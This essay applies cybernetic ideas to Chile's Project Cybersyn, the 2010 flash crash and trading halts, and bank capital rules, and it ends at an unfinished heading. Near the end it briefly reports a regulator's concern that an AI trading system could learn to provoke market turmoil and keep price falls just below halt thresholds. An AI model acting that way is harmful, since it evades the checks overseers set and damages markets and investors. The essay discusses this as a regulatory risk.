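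He called the design the *viable system model* and based it on the human nervous system. It has five numbered parts. In a state enterprise, System 1 consists of the plants, which largely run themselves. System 2 passes production figures between the plants and up to System 3, the director of operations. System 4 plans for the future, and System 5 is the chief executive, who sets the overall direction. Systems 4 and 5 intervene in daily production only when the lower levels have failed to solve a serious problem.

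The same structure repeats at every level. A plant belongs to an enterprise, the enterprise to an industrial sector with its own committee, the sector to CORFO, and CORFO to the nation. Each level deals only with what the level below could not handle, so it never needs a full description of the lower level's operations.

Alarms connect the levels. When a production figure leaves its normal range, the enterprise's interventor receives a warning, which Beer called an *algedonic signal*, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. The interventor then has a fixed time to deal with the problem in whatever way seems best. If the time runs out first, the alarm goes to the sector committee, and after that to CORFO's management. Beer called the choice of these time limits "designing freedom". If a limit is too short, headquarters takes over problems that the factory would have solved, and if it is too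 long, a shortage at one factory has time to spread to its customers.

An invented example shows how much work this could save headquarters. Suppose 100 enterprises each report five figures a day, and each figure can be at any of 16 levels. Together they can send up to 2,000 bits a day. If only one figure in fifty is abnormal, there are about ten alarms a day, and 71 bits are enough on average to identify them. If the enterprises fix nine out of ten problems in time, about one a day reaches headquarters, which takes about 10 bits. But this assumes that the problems are unrelated and that the enterprises can fix most of them alone, and neither would be true in a national fuel shortage.

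### What the team built

Chile's state computer company owned four mainframe computers but could offer the project time on only one. Beer therefore designed a system with many telex machines (typewriters that send text over telephone lines) and a single computer. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, an adaptation of the 2011 book, reports that the team found 400 of these machines in storage, where they had been since the previous government bought them. The team used them to start building *Cybernet*, the network that enterprises used to send in their production figures once a day.

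Engineers visited the plants, drew flowcharts of how each one worked and chose about five variables to monitor, such as the energy or raw materials used. The team also recorded absenteeism as a measure of "social unease". A suite of programs called *Cyberstride* discarded the figures within their normal range and used statistical forecasting to estimate whether each remaining figure was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. Beer hoped to catch problems before they did harm, so that the government would not have to rely on error-controlled regulation. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972.

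The other two parts achieved less. *CHECO*, a simulator on which officials could try out economic policies, never got beyond experiments. The operations room, with seven chairs in a circle and screens on the walls, became the project's most famous image. The team finished the prototype only in December 1972, and it never became operational. Its screens showed slides and had no connection to a computer, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand, as Cosma Shalizi notes in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a critical reading of Medina's book.

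By May 1973 the system included, at least partly, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries. These numbered more than 100 and brought in half of the sector's revenue, according to figures Medina takes from Allende's message to Congress. The system did not include private firms.

The data also arrived late. Processing delays on the team's first computer exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. Raúl Espejo (2022), who directed the team's work, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that he and his colleagues called a delay of a few days "almost real time". This was a great improvement for ministers, who had been waiting six months for economic statistics, but it was of little use to factory managers. The web page *Beer's ideas* repeats a story about the manager of a cement factory who noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine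 to sort it out. Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage arrived several days later. Managers who got nothing from the system had little reason to send it their figures, and the team had to keep reminding them to do so.

In practice, the time limit meant to protect the factories was not applied. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. In Medina's book, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". On either account, headquarters learned of a problem before the factory had a chance to solve it. In the invented example, headquarters would have received all ten alarms a day instead of one.

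### The truckers' strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truckers went on strike after trying to stop the government from creating a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them in trying to shut down the economy.

Flores responded by proposing a command centre in the presidential palace, where about 35 people from the cabinet, the coalition parties and the trade unions could make decisions together. He added separate centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines and a secret telephone network with 84 numbers linked the centres. About 2,000 telex messages a day came in from all over the country. An interventor running out of fuel could ask the sector committee, which would look for an enterprise with fuel to spare and a truck to carry it. Officials could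 also find out which roads were still open. Gustavo Silva, then in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks still loyal to the government to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

The network enlarged both channels that limited Ashby's general, the reports coming in and the orders going out, though it could not supply more trucks. With one truck for every 200 strikers, officials could avoid wasted journeys and choose which factories to save, but they could not replace the normal traffic.

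Beer's alarms were also least suited to this kind of disturbance, because it hit everyone at once and no factory could solve it alone. Shalizi concludes that the officials seem to have made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. That is a little too harsh on the principles, because Beer had wanted units to have direct links so that one could absorb another's troubles. Factories that shared fuel and trucks were doing roughly that, although sector committees arranged it. But the strike is very little evidence about the software. A fast written channel helped by connecting people who had the authority to act.

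How much production the network saved is harder to establish. In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, the economist Sebastian Edwards (2026) used monthly data for twenty industrial sectors to estimate how each would have fared in the strike, given its dependence on trucking. Total industrial output fell by about 9 per cent. The four sectors to which the government gave priority did an average of 17 index points better than his model predicted. When he assigned the priority label at random, however, the gap between priority and other sectors was at least as large as the real one about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The gains were concentrated in sectors with state-owned enterprises, simple supply chains and help from the army with distribution, so they can't all be attributed to the telex. Food and beverages, which needed coordination most, got no measurable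 protection from their priority status.

The network did not end the strike, but it probably gave Allende time and a better bargaining position. New Statesman's *New Times*, a favourable account, reports that the government defeated the strike after 24 days. However, the settlement was political, and Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet.

### Local autonomy or central control

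People disagreed about what Cybersyn was while the team was still building it. In early 1973 the Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* ran a headline saying the government was controlling the country by computer, and two British magazines criticised the system as too centralised. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) similarly describes it as a way for "powerful men" to make decisions about production, labour and transport. On the left, Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) dismisses it as "a masterful branding effort".

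*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) gives a more sympathetic reading, in which the project matters because it combined scattered data collection with selective escalation and human decisions. This is accurate as a description of Beer's plans. Espejo likewise thinks the viable system model was the real contribution and that critics have focused too much on the technology.

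The critics are closer to the truth about what actually happened. Workers were supposed to help model their own factories, but engineers often talked down to them or dealt only with the managers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. One team member wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that people accepted the work only as a tool for "more effective traditional management". Still, the system was not a powerful instrument of control, because its warnings arrived days late and it covered about a quarter of the nationalised industries.

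The equipment did not favour autonomy, since the same telex machines and software could operate with or without the time limits. Medina suggests, in a passage that Shalizi quotes, that removing the safeguard might have taken no more than someone walking down the hall from the telex room. During 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems, and he warned that if people took the invention apart, its tools could become "instruments of oppression".

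### Hayek's alternative

Beer wanted factories to absorb most of the economy's variety and officials to handle the remainder. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had argued that prices could handle that remainder without officials. Much of the knowledge an economy needs, he wrote, concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or surplus stock. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, so Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions.

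That person still has to fit those decisions in with everyone else's, and Hayek used tin to show how this happens. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and people who use tin begin to use less without needing to know which happened. Others switch to substitutes, and then to substitutes for the substitutes. Hayek compared prices to "a system of telecommunications" that lets each producer watch a few pointers.

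In Ashby's terms, which Hayek did not use, a price reduces many possible causes to one number, and thousands of regulators respond to it, each with local knowledge, so no single regulator needs enough variety for the whole economy. Beer and Hayek agree about leaving decisions to the people nearest the problem, but differ over how to handle what those people cannot settle alone. An alarm from Cyberstride meant only that something was wrong at a particular plant, and a committee still had to work out what it was and who could help. A rise in the price of coal gives every user a reason to burn less, including users whom no committee would have thought to ask. But prices direct scarce coal to whoever will pay most, and during the strike the government wanted supplies to go to the sectors it had chosen.

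Chile was not a fair test of the two, because its prices could not move freely. Edwards (2023), in *The Debauchery of Currency and Inflation*, describes strict and widespread price controls, shortages, black markets and inflation that, measured over six months, exceeded an annual rate of 1,500 per cent. Hayek accepted that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid. Cybersyn was trying to detect shortages by telex while the government suppressed the price changes that usually signal them.

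Faster computers answer only part of Hayek's argument. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later proposed using modern computation to plan production in physical units, but *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* lists obstacles that remain, among them conflicting goals, innovation and people who distort the data they report. Shalizi suspects that people would have distorted Cybersyn's data too if the system had ever mattered enough. Employees at MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, already had a motive to distort the production figures, which they used as a basis for bonuses.

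### What the coup left untested

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew his government, and he died that day. The military tried and failed to understand the system, and dismantled the room.

Beer always maintained that the system would work properly only as a whole, but it was never run that way. Nobody therefore knows whether factories would have solved most of their problems within the time limits, or whether officials would have let them try without interfering. Both depend on how people behave over years of ordinary business, and the project's only real trial was an emergency that lasted a few weeks.

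The delays would be easy to fix now. Shalizi points out that Cyberstride would run on anyone's phone and that every manager could have a copy, though it is then less clear why the factories should send their figures to a central office. Faster reporting would not have helped with the choice of what to measure. Cybersyn monitored production, while the government's worst troubles were inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit and the threat of violence. Flores, whom Allende made economy minister after the strike, came to think that even a finished system could not have dealt with these. Beer later conceded that his model "could not adequately represent changes that had come about during Allende's term".

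## The flash crash of 2010: human regulators and trading at machine speed

Cybersyn's warnings reached officials days late. Financial regulators have the same problem on a much shorter time scale, because computers can move prices faster than anyone can read them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that no economic news could explain such a brief change. A computer started a five-second pause in the futures market while nobody knew what was wrong, and according to the official account, this pause stopped the fall there.

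### The sale and the pause

Two federal agencies oversee these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. Their staffs' joint report, summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traces the crash to a single large sale. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

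The company used a program that was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The likely first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and keep little of what they buy for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then started selling, increasingly to one another. In the last fourteen seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

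This churning made the selling program sell faster, because the program set its pace by volume alone. In Ashby's terms, it was a regulator that responded to the wrong variable. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders add another 10,000 to that minute's volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared.

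By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech given a year later, CME's chief operating officer, Durkin, said that at the end of the fall the price dropped 12.75 index points in about half a second. The last 6 points went in five milliseconds as *stop orders* for about 400 contracts took effect. A stop order to sell takes effect only when the price falls to a chosen level, so each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next.

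CME had a safeguard against such cascades, called stop logic. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* how it works. If stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, the exchange's computer stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new price from the orders that have accumulated, and normal trading resumes.

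On 6 May the E-mini reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The market recovered even though the mutual fund's program, the original disturbance, was still running. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 while prices were climbing.

### An outcome table for the pause

A simplified table shows how that was possible. The essential variable is the price of the E-mini, which is acceptable if it stays near what buyers would pay if they had a moment to assess the market. Each row is a possible cause of the fall in price.

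| What is driving the price down | Trading continues | Trading pauses for five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A program sells at any price | Runaway fall | Buyers catch up |
| Stop orders set one another off | Runaway fall | Buyers catch up |
| Fast traders pass contracts back and forth | Runaway fall | Buyers catch up |
| Buyers stay away because they distrust their data | Runaway fall | Buyers catch up, if five seconds is enough |
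| Shares really are worth less | Fall to the new value | The same fall, five seconds later |

The pause is a blanket response, with much the same result in each of the first four rows. Remedies aimed at the cause would have to differ by row, from stopping the program to suspending the stop orders or correcting the data, and choosing among them would require a diagnosis. In the last row, the pause achieves nothing but does little damage.

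The only information the exchange needed was that the price was about to move too far too fast. The pause was therefore error-controlled regulation, and it could work only because a computer could act while losses were still bearable.

The pause prevented everyone from trading E-minis for five seconds, including people with good reasons to sell. That was a small disruption in a market that often handled more than $200 billion of contracts a day. An hour's pause would have stopped a runaway fall equally well, but funds and banks would have been unable to protect themselves during it. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything. Many of the buyers who came back were probably programs, and the joint report lists time "for algorithms to reset their parameters" among the benefits of pausing.

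### When traders paused separately

Pauses in trading also caused much of the damage that afternoon. At about 2:45 many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because share prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to check whether the data were right and how much risk their firm was carrying. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

This was sensible for each firm, but the stock exchanges stayed open while the buyers left. *Market makers*, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had to quote prices at all times, and many did so with placeholder quotes as low as a cent. With no other buyers, computers matched real sell orders to those quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

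The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a volatile stock. Other exchanges did not have this rule, so orders moved to places with even fewer buyers, and Durkin blamed this for making things worse. CME's pause worked differently because the E-mini trades nowhere else. A blanket response therefore has to cover the whole market, because when only one exchange out of several stops, or one firm out of hundreds, trading continues with fewer buyers.

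After the close, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices, so an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price got nothing back. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 70 per cent of these trades were in exchange-traded funds, baskets of assets that trade like a single share, according to a letter by IDC (2010), which represents fund directors. CME did not have to cancel any E-mini trades.

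### What later research disputes

Durkin, who was defending the exchange where the contracts were traded, rejected the idea that the mutual fund caused the crash. He said its sale was a series of hundreds of small orders, most of which went through while prices were rising. That description is accurate, but it does not rule out the sale as the cause. During the thirteen minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The 35,000 contracts that the fund's program sold in that time were enough to account for the whole gap.

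In 2015 the American government partly blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London accused of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the E-mini's whole order book to the millisecond. They estimated that adding 2,400 contracts of sell orders, Sarao's usual amount, would lower the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The price actually fell by about 500 basis points. They found the official account of the large sale consistent with the data.

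They also built a simple market simulation to see when such a sale is dangerous. Two fast traders sell whenever the price has dropped twice in a row, while a third participant, representing everyone else, trades at random. When the third participant was chosen to act 80 per cent of the time, none of 100 simulated sessions crashed. At 50 per cent, 53 crashed, and adding selling pressure like the mutual fund's raised this to 68. The exact figures mean little because the crash largely follows from the fast traders' rule, but the model shows how a sale that is harmless on one day can be ruinous on another.

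Fast traders, however, did not suddenly change their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues had records for all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week, and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the relation between their holdings and the price stayed much the same as the price fell. They traded enormous volumes in normal times but never had the capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence for a different weak point. Some traders normally keep the prices of futures and shares in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, and this activity broke down about a minute before the pause.

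The most serious challenge is that the pause may not have caused the recovery. CME Group told Congress in May 2010 that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while shares kept going down. But Aldrich and colleagues found that prices turned clearly upwards only about 15 seconds after futures trading resumed, and that futures and shares did not move together again until about 2:55. They also found that some trades made outside the exchanges had been reaching the public data feed up to 90 seconds late without being marked as late, so prices seemed to flicker between old and new values. The upturn came when these stale reports briefly stopped, so buyers may have returned because the data made sense again.

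Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and suggest that the futures pause may have helped only by accident, by leading the late reporters to stop as well. If so, the pause worked in a way its designers hadn't planned, as one hopes a blanket response can. With only one crash to study, researchers can't separate the effect of the pause from everything else that happened in the same minute, so the case for it rests on timing and a plausible mechanism.

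### Milliseconds, seconds and months

A price change in Chicago took 7 or 8 milliseconds to affect orders on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey, while a blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds. The trading pause lasted a thousand times as long as the final 6-point drop, but it ended before any official could have picked up a telephone.

Explaining the crash took far longer. The staffs of the two agencies published preliminary findings after twelve days, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the main report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash, or about 2.5 million times the length of the pause. CME had detailed records of its own market almost at once, but the SEC had to piece together trading on many separate exchanges. Even with perfect records, people could not have diagnosed the problem in time to act on it.

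### The rules that followed

The first new rule, in force from June 2010, applied to individual shares. If the price of any S&P 500 share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the United States for five minutes. This closed the gap between exchanges, but a single trade at an absurd price could halt a share that had nothing wrong with it, a flaw that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, acknowledged in InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*.

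*Limit up-limit down* bands later replaced this rule. They forbid trades too far above or below a share's average price over the preceding five minutes, so a one-cent trade in Accenture could not happen under them. Trading stops only if the price stays at the edge of the band. The band is attenuation, since it removes extreme prices while letting ordinary trading continue, and the halt is a blanket response.

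Durkin had warned that halting shares one at a time would create new confusion, because nobody can value an index fund properly when some of its shares are frozen. This happened on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands set off nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of their holdings, because the traders who normally close such gaps could not tell what the holdings were worth or whether they could sell them.

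Regulators also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole stock market, which had been falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The 2010 crash never reached the first. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that under the newer thresholds, falls of 7 and 13 per cent each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On two of those days, prices finished well below the level at which trading had stopped. The economy really had become worth less, as in the last row of the table, so these further falls were not a failure of the rule.

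China's experience with trading halts was much worse. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Falling prices triggered both measures on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulators withdrew the rule that night. With the two thresholds so close together, investors had reason to sell before trading stopped, so a halt that everyone can anticipate may add to the selling it is meant to stop.

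Short pauses in futures trading are better regarded, though much of the evidence comes from the exchange that runs them. When share index futures dropped one evening in December 2018, CME paused them several times for ten seconds. It accepted orders that named a price and rejected those to trade at whatever price was available. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reported the exchange's claim that this prevented even harder falls. Rejecting orders that named no price is attenuation aimed at programs that sell without regard to price.

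Other checks apply before an order reaches the market. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes automatic systems that reject orders above a maximum size, beyond a customer's credit limit or at prices far from the current one. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to run comparable checks on share orders. These checks are a form of attenuation suited to catching plain mistakes. They might well not have stopped the sale of 6 May, which came as hundreds of modest orders from a solvent customer. They also fail if firms neglect them. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, and the SEC later found that the firm's checks had been inadequate.

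Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, expected the reforms to help but did not rule out another crash with a different trigger. The new stock-market rules did not cover the later flash events in American government bonds in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016.

### The audit trail and trading by AI

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the *consolidated audit trail*, a database that tracks orders and trades in American shares and options, to help regulators explain crashes sooner. This is amplification, since it enlarges the channel through which regulators learn what happened. Firms have until the following morning to send in their data, so the database does not help regulators act during a crash, but it does help them work out what went wrong and choose better thresholds for next time.

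The SEC may soon take control of the database. According to Newsroom America, it proposed on 20 November 2026 to rescind the rule that created the database. The SEC would take over from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible, and Congress would pay instead of the industry, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The securities industry's trade group supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would run its main source of information itself instead of relying on organisations it supervises, but its ability to monitor the market would depend on its budget.

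Some of regulators' concerns about AI in trading resemble the problems of 2010. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised authorities to adapt their trading halts to crashes that AI-driven trading might cause. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI systems might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. A pause is fairly well suited to that danger, because it stops a thousand programs as easily as one. The Bank also raised the possibility that a trading system could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to bring it about. Pauses would work less well against such a system, because if it had also learned the thresholds for a halt, it could do its damage while keeping the fall in price too slow to trigger one.

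High speed does not by itself put a market beyond human regulation. People regulated the E-mini on 6 May 2010 by deciding beforehand that a move of 6 points was too far and that a pause of five seconds was long enough. The machine carried out their decision, much as a thermostat does. The designers had to know in advance what harm would look like and express it as a number that a computer could check within milliseconds, but they did not have to foresee a mutual fund's hedge, late data or traders passing contracts back and forth.

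## Bank supervision: simple rules or supervisors with their own AI

The exchange that paused trading in 2010 had one price to watch, but a bank can fail for many reasons, such as bad mortgages, fraud or a currency crash, often after years of looking healthy. Regulators deal with this mainly by making banks hold enough *capital*, the funding that comes from shareholders and does not have to be repaid. Losses reduce capital first. A bank with £100 of loans, £96 of debts and £4 of capital can still pay everyone it owes after losing £3, but not after losing £5.

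Regulators disagree about how finely to adjust each bank's required capital to its risks, and about whether people can still supervise banks that use AI.

### From 30 pages to 616

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, argued that complex finance needs simple rules. A dog catches a frisbee by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant, without calculating the frisbee's flight. Haldane and Madouros thought that regulators should use similar rules of thumb to catch a crisis, and that regulators had instead been relying on complex rules.

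Their main evidence was the growth of the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank capital. The first, in 1988, was 30 pages long. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* describes it as built around a capital ratio of 8 per cent. The accord sorted assets into five classes, with risk weights from zero to 100 per cent. A £100 loan with a weight of 50 per cent counted as £50, so the bank needed £4 of capital for it.

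In 1996 regulators began to let banks use their own statistical models to work out the capital they needed for trading. Basel II extended this to loans in 2004 and ran to 347 pages. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, ran to 616 pages. Over a generation, the number of calculations a large bank had to make rose from single figures to several million. Britain went from one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011. As the financial system grew more complex, regulators in effect followed the slogan version of Ashby's law and made regulation more complex too.

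### Which measure predicted the failures

Haldane and Madouros compared the Basel risk-weighted ratio with the *leverage ratio*, which is capital divided by unweighted total assets. (Despite the name, a higher leverage ratio means a safer bank.) They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they went into resolution or needed government intervention.

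The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, while their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets, was available for 45 of the banks and had about ten times the explanatory power of the Basel ratio.

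By contrast, among 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. One is that risk weights may work better where risks are easier to estimate, which would fit their theory. The other is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them into riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio had stopped being a good warning sign because regulators were using it as a rule.

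They tested whether complexity helps even with simple banks by fitting models to random samples of the American banks and predicting failures among about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times. One model combined five standard indicators of a bank's health. When fitted to 100 banks, it did worse than any of the five alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks it did better than the equal-chance forecast, but still worse than a single indicator, the share of assets held as cash, bank deposits and government bonds. This supports their case for simplicity but does not show whether banks had been adapting to the leverage rule.

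All this evidence comes from one crisis. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a later Bank of England paper, also found that simple indicators often did better than complex ones at predicting which banks would fail in that crisis. In the journal version, Aikman and colleagues say that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are limited and extreme losses are relatively common.

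### Why more detail can make predictions worse

A statistical model can be wrong on average because it leaves out things that matter (bias), or its estimates can change too much from one sample of data to another (variance). The expected squared error of its estimates is the square of the bias plus the variance. Adding detail to the model usually lowers the bias but raises the variance, because there are more numbers to estimate from the same data.

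Suppose a simple model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 100 divided by the number of observations, while a detailed model has no bias but ten times the variance. With 25 observations, the simple model's squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the detailed model's is 40. Their errors are equal at 100 observations. With 400, the detailed model's error is 2.5, compared with 9.25 for the simple one.

Banks may need centuries of data before complex risk models outperform simple ones. Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a known formula and then forecast how much they would vary. When the formula's parameters had to be estimated from the data, a much simpler model forecast better than the correct formula until the sample exceeded 100,000 trading days, or about 400 years. The figure depends on the formula they chose, but a typical credit risk model uses only 20 to 30 years of data,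 which is barely one crisis cycle.

### A buffer does not need to know what hit it

A simple capital rule can outperform a complex one without contradicting Ashby, because his theorem applies only when no outcome repeats within a column of the outcome table. In the column for a bank with capital of 4 per cent of its assets, the bank survives in every row where the loss is smaller than that, whether the cause was a fraud or a fall in house prices. Like the tortoise's shell, capital absorbs these disturbances without anyone identifying them. If 950 of 1,000 possible disturbances cost less than 4 per cent of assets, supervisors need responses only for the other 50.

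The buffer still has to be large enough. Basel III set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 per cent, but Haldane and Madouros calculated that the world's largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis. Capital also does little for a solvent bank that runs out of cash because its depositors all leave at once. Basel III separately requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis.

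Risk weights are a different kind of regulation, because they try to match a bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets. Ashby's law applies to them, and under it random variation in the responses contributes nothing to regulation. Millions of parameters give regulators a huge range of possible capital requirements, but if much of the difference between two banks' requirements is estimation error, that part is no more useful than a difference set by tossing a coin. The statistical case for simple rules is therefore close to what Ashby's law would predict.

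### Banks adapt to the rule

A leverage ratio treats all assets alike. If the minimum is 3 per cent, £100 of government bonds and £100 of speculative property loans both require £3 of capital, so a bank that has reached its limit can raise its expected profit by swapping the bonds for the loans. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. The same problem was why regulators wanted risk weights. In Ashby's terms, the bank is now an opponent that knows the rule and looks for disturbances that the capital buffer does not cover.

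The damage may be modest. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) modelled banks that must raise their capital to meet a leverage requirement. The banks take somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than makes up for it, so they become less likely to fail. Estimates from actual banks also pointed to some increase in risk-taking.

Complex rules don't protect against this kind of adaptation, because each additional parameter gives a bank something else to exploit. Haldane and Madouros thought detailed risk weights offered "near-limitless scope for arbitrage". They wanted the leverage ratio to be at least as important as the risk-weighted ratio, not just a backstop. Each rule then covers a weakness of the other. The risk-weighted limit constrains a bank that makes many risky loans, and the leverage limit constrains one whose models understate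 its risks. To get around both, a bank must find something that neither rule counts properly.

### The case for supervisors with their own AI

AI could make such loopholes much easier to find. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, give the example of a bank that uses AI to find forms of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that are economically the same as a loan but that the leverage ratio treats differently. They argue that supervisors who rely on PDF reports, periodic inspections and conversations will not keep up.

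They worry even more about speed in a crisis. When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to *stay*, by holding its assets or buying more, or to *run*, by selling and hoarding cash. The first to run gets the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*.

In the model, an investor who runs gets nothing. Staying costs c whether or not there is a crisis, and pays b only if there isn't one. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ, which lies between 0 and 1 and can't be observed exactly. An investor who is undecided between running and staying treats every possible share of runners as equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ, and staying is worth θb − c on average. This is zero when θ equals c/b, which is the threshold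 below which a system suffers a run.

Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that AI investors always get out in time if they run, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors who are AI, the critical level becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human investors, systems with a resilience below 0.30 suffer a run. If half the investors are AI, the critical level rises to 0.40, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 suffers a run that it would have avoided with only human investors. If all of them are AI, the critical level rises to 0.50.

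Better information does not change the critical level in the model, but it makes everyone stay invested above that level and run below it. Relying on the same public data can also make a run self-fulfilling, because it helps investors coordinate. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will smooth out small shocks and make large ones worse, and that crises that used to take days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours.

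The critical level rises because of the assumption about who can sell in time. Anything that helped human investors sell faster would have the same effect, and a slower AI would not. The type of AI may matter too. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, placed different systems in the same environment with the same goals. Programs that learned by trial and error which action worked best coordinated closely but were prone to something like bank runs. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. A supervisor would therefore have to find out which kind of AI each bank uses, rather than assume that all AI investors will run together.

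### Links, engines and automatic lending

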